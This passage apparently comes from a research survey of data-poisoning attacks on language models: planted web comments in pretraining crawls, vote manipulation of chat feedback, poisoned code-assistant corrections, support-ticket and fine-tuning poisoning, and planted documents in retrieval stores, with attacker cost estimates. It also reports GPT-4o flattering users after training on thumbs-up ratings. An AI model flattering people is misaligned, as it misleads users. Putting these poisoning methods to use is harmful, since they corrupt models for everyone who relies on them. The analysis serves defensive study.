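$$P(\text{include}) = P(\text{injectable}) \times P(\text{captured} \mid \text{injectable}) \times P(\text{not filtered} \mid \text{captured})$$

A page is injectable if an outsider can add text to it. The text is captured if it appears in the plain text that an extraction tool produces from the saved page. For comments, the researchers measured these steps:

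| Step | How they measured it | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | Searched 181,857 pages from a late-2025 crawl for traces of comment software | 3.4% |
| The comment survives text extraction | Replaced real comments with planted ones and ran Resiliparse, the tool used for Dolma 3 | 71.9% |
| The page passes rule-based filters | Checked for blocked addresses, bad length, odd symbols and repetition | 28.8% |
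| The page passes the English filter | Required a language score above 0.65 and at least two common English words | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality filter | Compared a classifier's score with the threshold for the page's topic | 47.1% |

The three filters together let through

$$0.288 \times 0.404 \times 0.471 \approx 0.055,$$

or about 5.5% of the pages that reached them. The whole chain gives

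$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013.$$

That is 0.13%, although Graf and colleagues give 0.15% in their introduction. To get 250 poisoned documents into the training set, the number that sufficed in the gibberish experiment of Souly and colleagues, an attacker would have to try

$$\frac{250}{0.0013} \approx 190{,}000$$

pages. The study gives a range of 100,000 to a million pages, and considers this feasible with automated commenting software.

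### How many comments would an attacker have to post?

The 190,000 pages are a random selection of crawled pages, and more than 96% of them have no comments. A bot can skip these pages with almost no effort. On pages that do have comments, the chance of inclusion is $0.719 \times 0.055$, or roughly 4%. By this estimate, 250 inclusions take about 6,300 posted comments, far fewer than 190,000.

The estimate leaves out each site's spam filter and moderators, which could push the number back up. The real comments that Graf and colleagues replaced had presumably got past both, but a bot's comment might not. If sites blocked nine out of ten bot comments, the attacker would need ten times as many attempts.

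The researchers did test posting on their own installations of WordPress, the software on 85% of the comment-bearing pages they list. Automated comments went through without an account and appeared in the extracted text. But these were default installations that allowed anonymous comments. On the live web, only about 23% of the listed pages accept comments from people without an account. (That figure is rough. It comes from an appendix that counts 372,883 comment-bearing pages, whereas 3.4% of the main sample is only about 6,200.)

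The target of 250 is also doubtful. The planted comments average 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens, so 250 of them contain around 12,500 tokens, compared with 420,000 in the 250 documents Souly and colleagues used. Matching that volume would take 8,400 surviving comments, which would require posting roughly 210,000. The number of separate appearances may matter more than their length, in which case 250 short comments could be enough, but Souly and colleagues did not test this.

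Graf and colleagues also compare the 0.13% with Wikipedia, which makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, and conclude that comments could affect more data than the whole encyclopedia. This assumes that the attacker tries every one of the billions of pages in the crawl. The two percentages also have different denominators, because the 0.13% is a share of crawled pages and the 0.067% is a share of the pages left after filtering. *Olmo 3* reports 252.6 billion crawled pages and 9.7 billion pages in the filtered web pool.

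Correcting the denominator makes the hypothetical campaign look larger. If about 7% of all crawled pages pass the filters, the same rate as for pages with ordinary comments, a campaign that reached every comment section would affect nearly 2% of the surviving pages. But nobody could run that campaign, so the 2% figure is a poor guide to what a real attacker could achieve, and the estimate of roughly 4% per comment is more useful.

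### Filters mostly judge the page

The filters keep 5.5% of pages with planted comments and 7.2% of pages with ordinary comments, and Graf and colleagues do not consider the planted text to have had a significant effect. Pages are mostly removed because they are not in English, are too short or are badly written. An attacker who comments only on well-written English pages would avoid much of that loss.

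Another test supports this reading. The researchers had a language model rewrite planted comments over several rounds, telling it whether each version had passed the filters. The rewritten comments were not significantly more likely to survive, as expected if the score depends mainly on the rest of the page.

Deduplication, which removes repeated text, could remove a comment that somebody posts in many places. It made no difference to survival in the HALFLIFE test, but that test used pages from a single crawl. Dolma 3 combines 104 crawls, and *Olmo 3* reports that deduplication cut the number of web documents by 75%. Many of the removed documents would have been repeat copies of the same page, so a comment doesn't necessarily disappear with them. The developers kept the most recent copy from each group of near-identical documents, which favours a recently planted comment unless a moderator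 has deleted it by the last crawl.

The developers of Dolma 3 also removed repeated passages within otherwise different documents, but only passages of at least 500 bytes. A 37-word comment is normally less than half that length. They then repeated the highest-quality pages up to seven times in the final training mix, so a comment on one of those pages could appear several times.

### Other pipelines

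These figures all come from one open pipeline, and changing a single tool can change which pages survive. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) ran the same crawled pages through three text extractors and then applied identical filtering rules. Of the pages that survived with at least one extractor, 61% survived with only one.

It is hard to predict whether another extractor would let through more comments or fewer. *WCXB* (2026), a benchmark of extraction tools, finds that Resiliparse keeps 22.8% of unwanted text, compared with 6.6% for Trafilatura, the tool used for FineWeb. That suggests Trafilatura might also drop more comments, but Li and colleagues describe it as designed to capture comments, lists and tables, so it may not treat comments as unwanted text.

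Li and colleagues recommend running several extractors and keeping every page that survives with at least one of them, which gave them up to 71% more training text. A developer who does this would probably also admit more planted comments, since each page gets several chances to pass.

Filters also differ between developers. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), the technical report on a model trained on 20.7 trillion tokens, describes a pipeline that also starts from Common Crawl, with pages up to October 2025. The developers kept both Chinese and English pages, so their language filter would remove fewer pages. But they also fine-tuned two language models to rate documents and kept only those rated high-quality, which is probably a stricter test than Dolma 3's simple classifier. Both filters still rate whole documents, so one false sentence on a good page may not lower the rating much.

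### Why advertisements fail

Graf and colleagues found that the text of programmatic advertisements, which networks sell by automated auction, never reached the plain text extracted from web pages. Such advertisements might otherwise be an easier way in than comments, because anyone can pay an ad network to place text on thousands of sites, with no moderators to get past.

Among more than a million ad slots in Common Crawl's archive, the researchers found no text ads. The ads are missing because a site's page code includes only an empty slot and a script. When a person opens the page, the browser runs the script, an auction takes place and the winning ad fills the slot. Common Crawl saves the page code without running scripts, so it stores the empty slot.

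Some other crawlers do run scripts, so the researchers loaded 10,000 pages in an automated browser and let the ads appear. About three quarters of the slots then held a frame from another site, whose contents the browser hides from the surrounding page. Another 5.6% contained readable text, but none of it came from an advertiser. It consisted of Google's automatic topic links and stray program code. The result does not cover sponsored articles or other ads that a site's owner puts directly into the page.

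Comments that load by script could be lost in the same way. *No comments* (2021), which describes a tool for studying comment sections, warns that crawlers generally fail to collect sections that depend on Facebook. Graf and colleagues found Facebook's comment software on 19% of their pages with comments, though a page can have more than one comment system. Some of the pages in the 3.4% may therefore have comment sections that Common Crawl never stores.

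### Rewriting as a filter

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested whether this removes poison. They planted four kinds in pages that had already passed the filters, and had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. These are the shares of documents in which the poison survived:

| Planted text | What had to survive | Share of documents |
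|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | The trigger and the gibberish | 1.2% |
| A question repeated word for word after a trigger | The repetition | 1.0% |
| A harmful answer after a trigger | The trigger | 6.7% |
| A claim that one brand is better than its rival | The claim | 65.3% |

These results make sense because a good paraphrase preserves meaning and discards odd wording. The model drops a meaningless tag or a burst of random characters as noise, but keeps a false claim because the paragraph is about that claim. The harmful answers survived in 70% of documents, even though their triggers mostly disappeared. Rewriting can therefore break the link between trigger and answer that a backdoor depends on, while leaving objectionable content in the data.

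All the triggers in this test were artificial strings. The company name in a file path worked well as a trigger in the agent experiments on pretraining poison, and paraphrasing may be more likely to preserve it because it is ordinary information. Rewriting protects a model only if the developer also discards the original pages.

### Whether surviving comments change a model

Graf and colleagues chose favourable claims for their training runs because such claims survive rewriting and look like ordinary text. They wrote 60 short questions and answers for each of three pairs of rivals (Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, Pfizer and Moderna), always favouring the same company in each pair. They used 40 of each set of 60 as poison and kept 20 for testing. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights on Dolma 3's web text, with poison making up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of tokens.

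The test compared the probability a model gave to an answer favouring the planted brand with the probability it gave to the same answer with the names swapped. A model with no preference would score about 50%. The clean model with 1.3 billion weights scored 52.5%, and the one with 0.1% poison scored 71.5%, which is 19.0 points higher. After both models received the same clean fine-tuning, the difference was only 2.6 points.

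After fine-tuning, the poison rate made surprisingly little difference. At 0.001%, a hundredth of the poison, the shift was 11.2 points before fine-tuning and 2.3 after it. In the model with 709 million weights, the remaining shift was smaller at the highest poison rate (0.9 points) than at the lowest (1.5 points). Differences of a point or two are probably noise, and with only 20 test questions per pair, it is hard to be confident that a shift of 2.6 points is real.

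The wording of the poison matters here too. The figures so far are for text laid out as a chat between a user and an assistant, which would look odd in a comment section and is easy to filter. The researchers also tried plain questions and answers with no labels, which is closer to what people post. At a poison rate of 0.1%, the two formats shifted the models' preferences by these amounts, in percentage points:

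| Model size | Chat layout, before fine-tuning | Chat layout, after | No labels, before fine-tuning | No labels, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million weights | +18.6 | +7.4 | +17.7 | +9.0 |
| 150 million | +20.1 | +5.6 | +19.4 | +7.7 |
| 260 million | +19.6 | +4.9 | +19.6 | +2.0 |
| 709 million | +20.7 | +0.9 | +17.4 | +0.1 |
| 1.3 billion | +19.0 | +2.6 | +18.2 | −0.3 |

In the two largest models, the unlabelled text had essentially no effect after fine-tuning. This is the closest test of poisoning through comments, and it suggests that planted opinions may do little to a finished chatbot. The result may not hold for much larger models, however. Zhang, Rando and colleagues used chat-style poison at the same rate of 0.1% and found that planted preferences persisted through later training in a model with 7 billion weights.

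Even the lowest poison rate, 0.001%, comes to 59 million tokens in Dolma 3's final training mix of 5.93 trillion. At 50 tokens per comment, that is 1.2 million surviving comments, or about 30 million posted ones at the HALFLIFE survival rate. The 1.3-billion-weight model trained on only about 52 billion tokens, so the same rate amounts to some 10,000 surviving comments, or around 260,000 posted. How many an attacker would need depends on whether planting an opinion takes a fixed number of comments or a fixed share of the training data. These experiments can't settle that, because they increased the training data and the model size together.

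## Experiments with user feedback and fine-tuning data

A comment posted on a web page has an estimated chance of about 4% of reaching the Dolma 3 training set, and its author never finds out whether it did. Chatbot users can get text into training data more directly, because several providers train on their customers' conversations and ratings. Outsiders can also contribute training data when a company fine-tunes a model on its own records, since customers wrote part of those records.

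### Which providers train on chats and ratings

According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on what individuals type into ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent, unless they opt out. Google uses people's chats to train generative models while a setting called Keep Activity is on, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. Microsoft may also train on conversations with the consumer version of Copilot unless users opt out.

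Anthropic used to train on consumer chats only if users had opted in. In *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), it told existing users that to keep using its chatbot, Claude, they had to choose by 8 October 2025 whether to allow training. Anthropic presents this as a free choice. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, classes it as opt-out, because Anthropic may train on chats unless the user turns the setting off.

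In the most recent change, GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) announced that from 24 April 2026 the company would train on individual-plan users' interactions with Copilot, its coding assistant, unless they opt out. GitHub had earlier trained on Microsoft employees' interactions, and says that programmers then accepted more of Copilot's suggestions.

Ratings often have rules of their own:

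| Provider | Individuals' conversations | Ratings | Business customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | May train on them unless the user opts out | May train on the whole conversation, even if the user has opted out | No training unless the organisation opts in |
| Google (Gemini) | Trains on them while Keep Activity is on | Uses the feedback and up to 24 hours of earlier chats, even with the setting off | Different terms may apply to work and school accounts |
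| Anthropic | May train on them if the user allows it | Stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it | The 2025 change does not apply |
| GitHub (Copilot) | Trains on them unless the user opts out | Includes them, along with code the user accepted or edited | No training on Business or Enterprise data |

A rating therefore often supplies much more than one bit of information, because the provider may keep the entire conversation, including anything the user pasted into it. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* adds that the company removes the user's ID from feedback before using it. This protects privacy, but could also make it harder to notice that 200 suspicious ratings came from one person, unless someone checks before the IDs are removed.

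These policies describe what the companies may do, but not how much a rating counts in training or which ratings the companies throw away.

### A shift without an attacker

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a detailed account of user ratings changing a product. On 25 April 2025, the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter people, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. Training had included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this signal and several other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. Users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one, so their ratings probably made the problem worse.

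It is unclear how much of the shift came from the ratings, because the same update also changed how the model learned from memory and newer data. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and does not report retraining the model without the ratings, which would have isolated their effect. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributed the shift to too much focus on short-term feedback.

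OpenAI's tests mostly missed the change. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the good evaluation and user trial results. The user trial relied partly on thumbs ratings, so it was poorly suited to detecting a fault in those ratings. OpenAI began restoring the earlier model on 28 April, and the process took about a day.

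Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thinks any training on thumbs-up data is risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

No attacker was involved here. A huge number of users leaned slightly in the same direction, so the episode does not show that a small group could steer ChatGPT with a few accounts whose votes mix with everyone else's. OpenAI noticed the flattery within days because it affected conversations everywhere. If votes had instead taught the model a false answer to one unusual question, the problem could easily have taken much longer to find.

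### Rewarding an answer the model might have given

Earlier experiments on fine-tuning data gave the attacker more control than a user has. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), Wan, Wallace and colleagues wrote both the inputs and the outputs of their poisoned examples. As few as 100 examples made models treat a chosen phrase as negative, or produce broken output when it appeared, across hundreds of tasks that were not in the training data. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) tested similar attacks on preference data, where the attacker tampers with pairs of better and worse answers. Across 21 models, it found a log-linear relationship between the poison rate and attack strength.

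*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a chatbot user, who can't write the model's answers, can poison the model just by choosing prompts and voting on the answers. In one test, the attacker wants the model to treat an invented African animal called a wag as real.

The attacker asks the model to pick at random between two statements, one saying that wags are real and one saying that they aren't. The attacker upvotes the response when the model picks the false statement and downvotes it when the model picks the true one. The provider later trains on these ratings together with everyone else's. In a stronger version, the attacker also adds the plain question that other users might ask, so that the model associates the false statement with that question.

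The attacker uses the random choice because a normal prompt almost never produces the claim that wags exist, which leaves nothing to upvote. Instructing the model to make the claim produces the right text, but rewarding text that the model was certain to write changes the model very little.

The reason lies in the preference-tuning loss. The main experiments used KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), a method that learns from single upvotes and downvotes. It lowers the average, over all rated answers, of

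$$1-\sigma\big(\beta f\,(r-z_0)\big), \qquad r=\log \pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)-\log \pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer, and $f$ is $+1$ for an upvote and $-1$ for a downvote. The model in training gives the answer with probability $\pi_{\text{new}}$, and the model before tuning gave it with probability $\pi_{\text{old}}$. The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, $\beta$ is a constant, and $z_0$ measures how far the model as a whole has moved from its starting point. After an upvote, the loss falls when the model becomes more likely to give that answer than it was before.

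Now suppose that the model has only two possible answers and gives the false one with probability $p=\sigma(s)$, where $s$ is a score that training can raise or lower. Then

$$\frac{d\log p}{ds}=1-p,$$

so an upvote barely changes $s$ if the false answer is nearly certain. It changes $s$ much more if the answer is rare, but then the attacker seldom sees the answer and seldom gets to vote for it. Averaged over many attempts, the push from upvotes is proportional to $p(1-p)$. Downvoting the true answer contributes the same amount again, for a total proportional to

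$$2p(1-p),$$

which is largest at $p=0.5$. If the false answer has a probability of 1% or 99%, each attempt achieves only about a twenty-fifth as much.

Hillel and colleagues also explain the choice by saying that the training signal is strongest where $r$ is near zero. That can't be the whole reason, because the tuned model and the original are identical when training starts, so $r$ is zero for every answer. At that point, the signal differs between answers because of the factor $1-p$.

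DPO (direct preference optimisation) compares two answers to the same prompt. When only two answers are possible, every pair containing both has an equally strong effect on $s$, whatever $p$ is. But two answers drawn at random differ with probability $2p(1-p)$. This probability is highest for an even split, which is therefore again the most useful.

Models roughly follow the request to choose at random. GPT-5, which the researchers used only to check this step, gave the planted answer 43% of the time, and Qwen 2.5, with 7 billion weights, gave it 47%. Zephyr, which is the same size as Qwen and was used for the main results, included the planted answer in 68% of its responses, sometimes with other text around it.

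### What the votes changed

The standard test used 2,000 rated examples, of which 200 were poisoned. The rest came from a public preference dataset. Hillel and colleagues tested the tuned model in two ways, by asking it to choose between a true and a false statement and by asking an open question. For the open questions, another language model judged whether the answer contained the planted content, and people checked a large sample of its verdicts. These are the results for the version of the attack with votes only:

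| Planted content | Poisoned examples | Chose the planted option | Gave it in an open answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented animal | 200 of 2,000 | 65% (5% before training) | Kept to its original answers |
| False financial news | 200 of 2,000 | 80.7% (34% before training) | Kept to its original answers |
| Insecure code | 200 of 2,000 | 53% | 60% |
| False facts, larger trial | 5,000 of 10,000 | Not part of this trial | 16% |
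| Invented animal, trained with DPO | 200 of 2,000 | 11% gain over the original model | 5% |

The 65% figure is for the version that includes the likely question; without the question, it was 51%. Scores on a short general-knowledge benchmark hardly changed, so a provider that checked only such scores would not notice a problem.

The multiple-choice figures probably overstate the attack's strength. The poisoned prompts give the model two statements and reward it for picking the false one, and the multiple-choice test also gives it two statements. A model could score well on that test by learning which kind of option to pick, without becoming more likely to mention wags when somebody simply asks about them.

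Another result supports this reading. When the researchers wrote false answers to plain questions directly into the training data, the same number of poisoned examples led the model to make the false claim in 93% of open answers. KTO can therefore teach the model a falsehood that it repeats unprompted. But what the model learned from the artificial prompts mostly did not carry over. Even with 2,000 of the 5,000 examples poisoned, it went back to its original answers about invented animals and financial news. The 16% came from a preliminary trial in which half of all the feedback was malicious.

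Insecure code is the exception, and the more worrying result. The poisoned examples trained the model to switch off the check that a program is connected to the intended web service, which lets somebody in between read or alter the traffic. After 200 such examples, the model switched off the check in 60% of open-ended coding answers. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model prefer something it can already do than to make it accept a fact that contradicts its earlier training. That seems plausible, because this shortcut is common in public code. However, the test covered only one kind of flaw, and the published training and test examples both contact the same cryptocurrency exchange. The 53% on multiple choice means little by itself, since guessing would give 50%.

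The researchers also varied the amount of honest feedback. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time, compared with 34% for the original model. The number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share, much as Souly and colleagues found for backdoors in pretraining. But the clean feedback was about other subjects, so it gave the model no reason to reject the false news. On a real product, other people would ask about the stock market and upvote accurate answers.

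Hillel and colleagues describe the results with DPO as comparable to those with KTO. This overstates the effect of DPO, since KTO raised the rate of the false answer from 5% to 65% on the same material.

In these experiments, a script assembled the training examples from text generated beforehand and attached the ratings, so nobody cast live votes. The models were small and trained directly on those ratings. In the process OpenAI describes, ratings are one of several reward signals, and the others may discourage false answers. The experiments therefore establish a plausible mechanism for an attack on a commercial chatbot but give no usable estimate of how many votes it would take.

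### Feedback in code assistants

A code assistant can learn from programmers accepting, dismissing or correcting its suggestions. Unlike a vote, a correction contains text that the user wrote. In *FDI* (short for "feedback data injection"), Sun, Du and colleagues (2024) studied how an attacker could exploit this. The attacker uses ordinary accounts to submit unfinished code, receives suggestions and sends back "corrections" that contain the planted code.

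The damage depends on what the provider does with the feedback. Some systems train the model on users' corrections. Others use records of which suggestions users accepted to train a filter for insecure code or a program that ranks suggestions before anyone sees them. A system can also store a correction and give it to the next person who asks something similar, in which case the attack doesn't require any training.

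Sun, Du and colleagues built two systems to test this kind of poisoning. One reproduced Jigsaw, a code generator that retrieves past corrections as examples for its model, and used GPT-3.5 to generate the code. Planted corrections made the system suggest dangerous operations, display spam and direct people to malicious web addresses. This is an attack through inference data because the model's weights never changed.

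The other system extended Fauxpilot, an open-source code-completion tool, so that it kept training on feedback. A small number of crafted corrections planted a backdoor, and the tool then suggested vulnerable code, advertisements and malicious libraries. The defences the researchers examined did not work well against these attacks.

This attacker gets much better information than someone who plants code in public repositories and hopes that a developer collects it. The attacker can choose a particular product, test it after each update and adjust the next batch. They can also work out which filters the provider uses by submitting several kinds of sample and seeing which ones have an effect. For example, some developers discard code with syntax errors, and Jigsaw ignores corrections that change too much of the original suggestion.

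Sun, Du and colleagues attacked their own reconstructions, so their results don't show that GitHub Copilot or any other commercial assistant is vulnerable. But Copilot now collects the kind of data they had in mind. Under the 2026 policy, GitHub may train on suggestions that individual users have accepted or modified, together with the surrounding code. An attacker could be one of those users and leave the training setting on.

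### One ticket among 5,000

A company that wants a model to handle its customers' questions may fine-tune one on old support tickets, call transcripts or customer records. Such a set is tiny by the standards of pretraining. In each pass through $N$ records, training lowers the average loss

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\theta),$$

so a single record has a weight of $1/N$, if all records count equally. Its influence is easier to see with numbers.

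Suppose that a company has 5,000 tickets and that an attacker wrote 50 of them, or 1%. The company trains in batches of 32 and goes through the set three times, which takes about 470 adjustments of the weights. The chance that a batch contains at least one poisoned ticket is

$$1-0.99^{32}\approx 27.5\%,$$

so about 130 of the adjustments include some poison. Within those batches, a poisoned ticket usually makes up a thirty-second of the training signal. By comparison, each page in Dolma 3's filtered web pool, with its 9.7 billion pages, has a share almost two million times smaller than one ticket's.

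A larger share of poisoned examples does not necessarily make the attack easier. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, their backdoor needed about as many poisoned examples in a small set as in a large one. The number of tickets a company has therefore makes little difference to its protection against a backdoor like theirs. A false claim about the refund period may be different, because honest tickets would contradict it and a small set contains fewer of them.

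The attacker's main advantage is that a ticket is much more likely than a web comment to end up in the training data. A company with only a few thousand tickets may well use most of them. If it keeps half, an attacker needs to send 100 tickets to get 50 into the fine-tuning set. At the estimated rate for web comments, an attacker would have to post about 1,250 to get 50 into Dolma 3.

When a company fine-tunes a model on support tickets, the customer's ticket becomes the request in each example, and the company's staff write the reply. Developers often compute the loss on the reply alone, in which case the model never learns to reproduce the customer's words directly. An outsider would then have to get the planted statement into the reply, perhaps by asking an employee to confirm particular wording. If the company trains on whole transcripts, the model learns from the customer's lines too.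 A contractor who edits the replies can insert the statement directly.

### Ten poisoned examples among a thousand

*PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest recent test of small fine-tuning sets, and comes from a different group than the code-assistant experiments. In its scenario, the attacker can write the replies, and a developer downloads the examples unchecked from a public source. The results also apply to anyone who can edit a private set.

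Researchers planted 10 poisoned examples among 1,000 clean ones and fine-tuned 12 open models with 2 to 32 billion weights. The attacker wants the model to include a chosen item in its output whenever it performs one kind of task, such as writing a poem from a title. The item could be a fixed word, such as "Guatemala", or anything from a category, such as any country in Central America. The task itself sets off the behaviour, without a secret trigger. One language model wrote the poisoned poems and stories, a second scored how naturally the item fitted in, and the researchers kept the best of up to three versions of each.

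For poems of medium length, the planted item appeared in 38.8% of outputs on average across models and attack designs. With the best design for each model, the rate exceeded 70% for 11 of the 12 models and reached 91.5% for the highest. On unrelated tasks, the item appeared in 0.47% of outputs on average, and scores on standard benchmarks changed by about one percentage point, so an ordinary evaluation would probably miss the poisoning.

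The design of the poison made a large difference. A fixed word that occurred once in each poisoned example later appeared in 26.0% of outputs, compared with 57.7% for a word that occurred five times. When the planted category was years, the models generalized beyond the examples. The ten poisoned texts contained only seven different years, but the models wrote an average of 39. Most of these had never occurred in the poison, so searching outputs for the planted years would miss them.

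Longer outputs were harder to poison. For a fixed word mentioned once, the success rate fell from 33.7% for texts of about 100 words to 11.4% for texts of about 1,000. Success was also lower when the input gave the model more information. It averaged 38.8% for poems, where the input was a title of about three words, and 22.0% and 12.3% for two kinds of story with longer inputs. In customer support, short replies may make poisoning easier, but long, specific tickets may make it harder. Sun, Suri and colleagues tested only creative writing, where a stray place name attracts little attention.

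The training method had the largest effect. Nearly all the results come from models trained with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common fine-tuning method that takes relatively little compute. It trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. In a comparison, the attack succeeded 43.1% of the time with LoRA and 4.7% when training updated every weight.

Sun, Suri and colleagues attribute the gap to dilution, since full fine-tuning spreads the poison's influence over many more weights. But they also used a learning rate ten times as high for LoRA. Souly and colleagues found that the learning rate strongly affects how many poisoned examples an attack needs, so the difference in rates could account for some of the gap. This comparison doesn't show that full fine-tuning is safe.

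Computing the loss on the request as well as the reply cut the average success rate from 38.6% to 17.7%. The researchers suggest this as a simple way to reduce the risk. But it may be the wrong choice for a company worried about its customers' tickets, because it would train the model on text that outsiders wrote.

### Do larger models resist better?

In *PoisonForge*, model size made no significant difference once the researchers had accounted for the design of the attack. But when Bowen, Murphy and colleagues fine-tuned 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights on data containing a small share of harmful examples, the larger models picked up the harmful behaviour faster (*Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, 2025). Wan and colleagues had also found larger models more vulnerable.

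The studies measured different things. Putting "1997" in a poem is easy for a model of any size, and Sun, Suri and colleagues trained for six passes, which may have given the smaller models time to catch up. Bowen and colleagues measured how quickly a model learns from little exposure, which could favor more capable models. *PoisonForge* also tested only two models above 10 billion weights. Those two had the highest average success rates of the twelve, but two models from one family are too few to establish a trend.

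PoisonBench likewise found that adding parameters did not by itself make models more resistant to poisoning. The studies disagree about whether size makes the problem worse, but none gives companies reason to expect that a larger model will protect them. Bowen and colleagues also found that OpenAI's GPT models remained vulnerable to poisoned fine-tuning data despite the moderation systems meant to screen it.

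### Making a model reveal other people's records

The attacks described above change a model's outputs. Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues showed in *Truth Serum* (2022) that planted examples can also make a model leak other people's data from the same training set.

Suppose a clinic trains a model to sort patients' records, and an attacker wants to know whether a certain person's record is in the training data. The attacker knows enough about the record to write copies of it, and plants a few in the training data with the wrong label. If the real record is absent, the model learns to give the wrong label with high confidence, but if it is present, its correct label counteracts the planted ones and lowers that confidence. The attacker only has to query the trained model and check its confidence.

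Without the planted copies, the real record might be so typical that the model's output on it would be much the same whether or not it had trained on it. The copies turn the record into an exception that the model can fit only by memorising it. Tramèr and colleagues found that poisoning less than 0.1% of a training set, or fewer than five tickets in the set of 5,000, could improve such attacks by a factor of 10 to 100. Their methods also helped attackers infer missing details of a record and extract secrets from training text.

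An attacker who already knows most of a record is a somewhat special case. *Teach LLMs to Phish* (Panda, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2024) considers an attacker who has only a vague idea of how the private data looks. The attacker plants a few dozen harmless-looking sentences with a similar structure. These teach the model to memorise the kind of detail that follows, such as a card number, so that it later memorises real ones as well. The attacker then extracts the secret by prompting the finished model with a similar sentence. This worked more than 10% of the time, and in some settings as much as 50%.

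More recent work poisons the model instead of the dataset. Many companies fine-tune an open model that somebody else trained. In *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025), Zhexin Zhang and colleagues planted a backdoor in such a model before release, so that its creator could later make fine-tuned versions repeat the requests in their training data. In a realistic setting with 5,000 fine-tuning examples, they recovered 76.3% of the requests exactly. The creator only needs to query the fine-tuned model, which anyone can do if a company puts it on its website as a support chatbot. If that chatbot was fine-tuned on support conversations, the requests are customers' messages, including any names, addresses and account details in them.

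## Experiments and disclosed flaws in private document stores and assistant memory

A company that uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) instead of fine-tuning keeps its customers' records out of the model's weights. But a planted document can affect answers as soon as the system indexes it, and outsiders write many of the documents companies keep. According to United Nations University's *The silent threat lurking in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the assistant in Microsoft's office software can draw on an organisation's emails, OneDrive files, SharePoint documents and Teams conversations.

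### Writing to a store without reading it

Outsiders' text can reach a private document store through emails, support tickets, calendar invitations, uploaded CVs, and supplier price lists that someone saves in a shared folder. The sender normally cannot tell whether the assistant has indexed the text.

Permissions determine how many people the planted text can affect. An assistant that respects them searches only what the user is allowed to open, so a planted email mostly affects answers to its recipients, while a supplier's file in a departmental folder can affect answers to everyone in the department.

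An employee with ordinary editing rights is in a much better position. They know which documents colleagues rely on and how colleagues word their questions, and they can change a line in a trusted file instead of adding a new file. They can then ask the assistant the targeted question to check whether the change worked.

### How a passage reaches the model

*Confundo* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual steps for adding a document to the store. The system splits the document into chunks of limited length, such as 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words. An embedding model then converts each chunk into a list of numbers, called a vector. Some systems also index the words themselves to match exact terms.

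When somebody asks a question $Q$, the system converts it into a vector too and scores every chunk $T$ by similarity:

$$S(Q,T)=\mathrm{Sim}\big(f_Q(Q),\,f_T(T)\big)$$

Here $f_Q$ and $f_T$ are the embedding models for questions and chunks (often the same model), and $\mathrm{Sim}$ is usually the dot product of the two vectors or the cosine of the angle between them. The system passes only the $k$ highest-scoring chunks to the language model, with $k$ typically between 3 and 10.

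A large store therefore gives little protection. A company may have a million legitimate chunks, but the model receives only a handful, and the attacker's text has to compete only with the chunks closest to the question.

A poisoned passage changes an answer only if it ranks among those few chunks and the model then relies on it. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) calls these the retrieval condition and the generation condition. They correspond to exposure and to mention given exposure in the restaurant experiment, and either can be the bottleneck.

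### Five passages for each question

Zou and colleagues ran the founding experiment on this kind of attack. Their attacker picks a question and a false answer, then adds five short texts to the store to make the model give that answer. The attacker cannot read the store or query the language model, and in the harder version of the test, the attacker also knows nothing about the retriever.

Each text consists of the question followed by a passage of about 30 words, written by a language model, that states the false answer as fact. Including the question satisfies the retrieval condition because it makes the text very similar to the question. If the attacker knows the retriever, an optimisation program can replace the question with wording that scores even higher for similarity, but this made little difference to the results.

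The researchers used three public collections of 2.7 million, 5.2 million and 8.8 million texts, with 100 factual questions for each. They planted five texts per question, and the system retrieved five texts to answer each one. Eight language models gave the attacker's answer to 88% to 99% of the questions, counting any output that contained the false answer. When people checked the outputs for one collection, GPT-4's rate fell from 97% to 92%.

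Zou and colleagues also tested simpler texts, which shows why an attacker needs both parts. These are the results for Natural Questions, a set of questions with a store of Wikipedia passages:

| Planted text | Share of the five retrieved texts that were planted | Questions answered with the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100% | 3% |
| A false passage alone | 48% | 69% |
| An instruction to give the false answer | 73% | 62% |
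| The question followed by a false passage | 96% | 97% |

In HotpotQA, another of the collections, the false passage alone succeeded every time. An attacker may therefore need no special technique if the passage is clearly about the question's subject.

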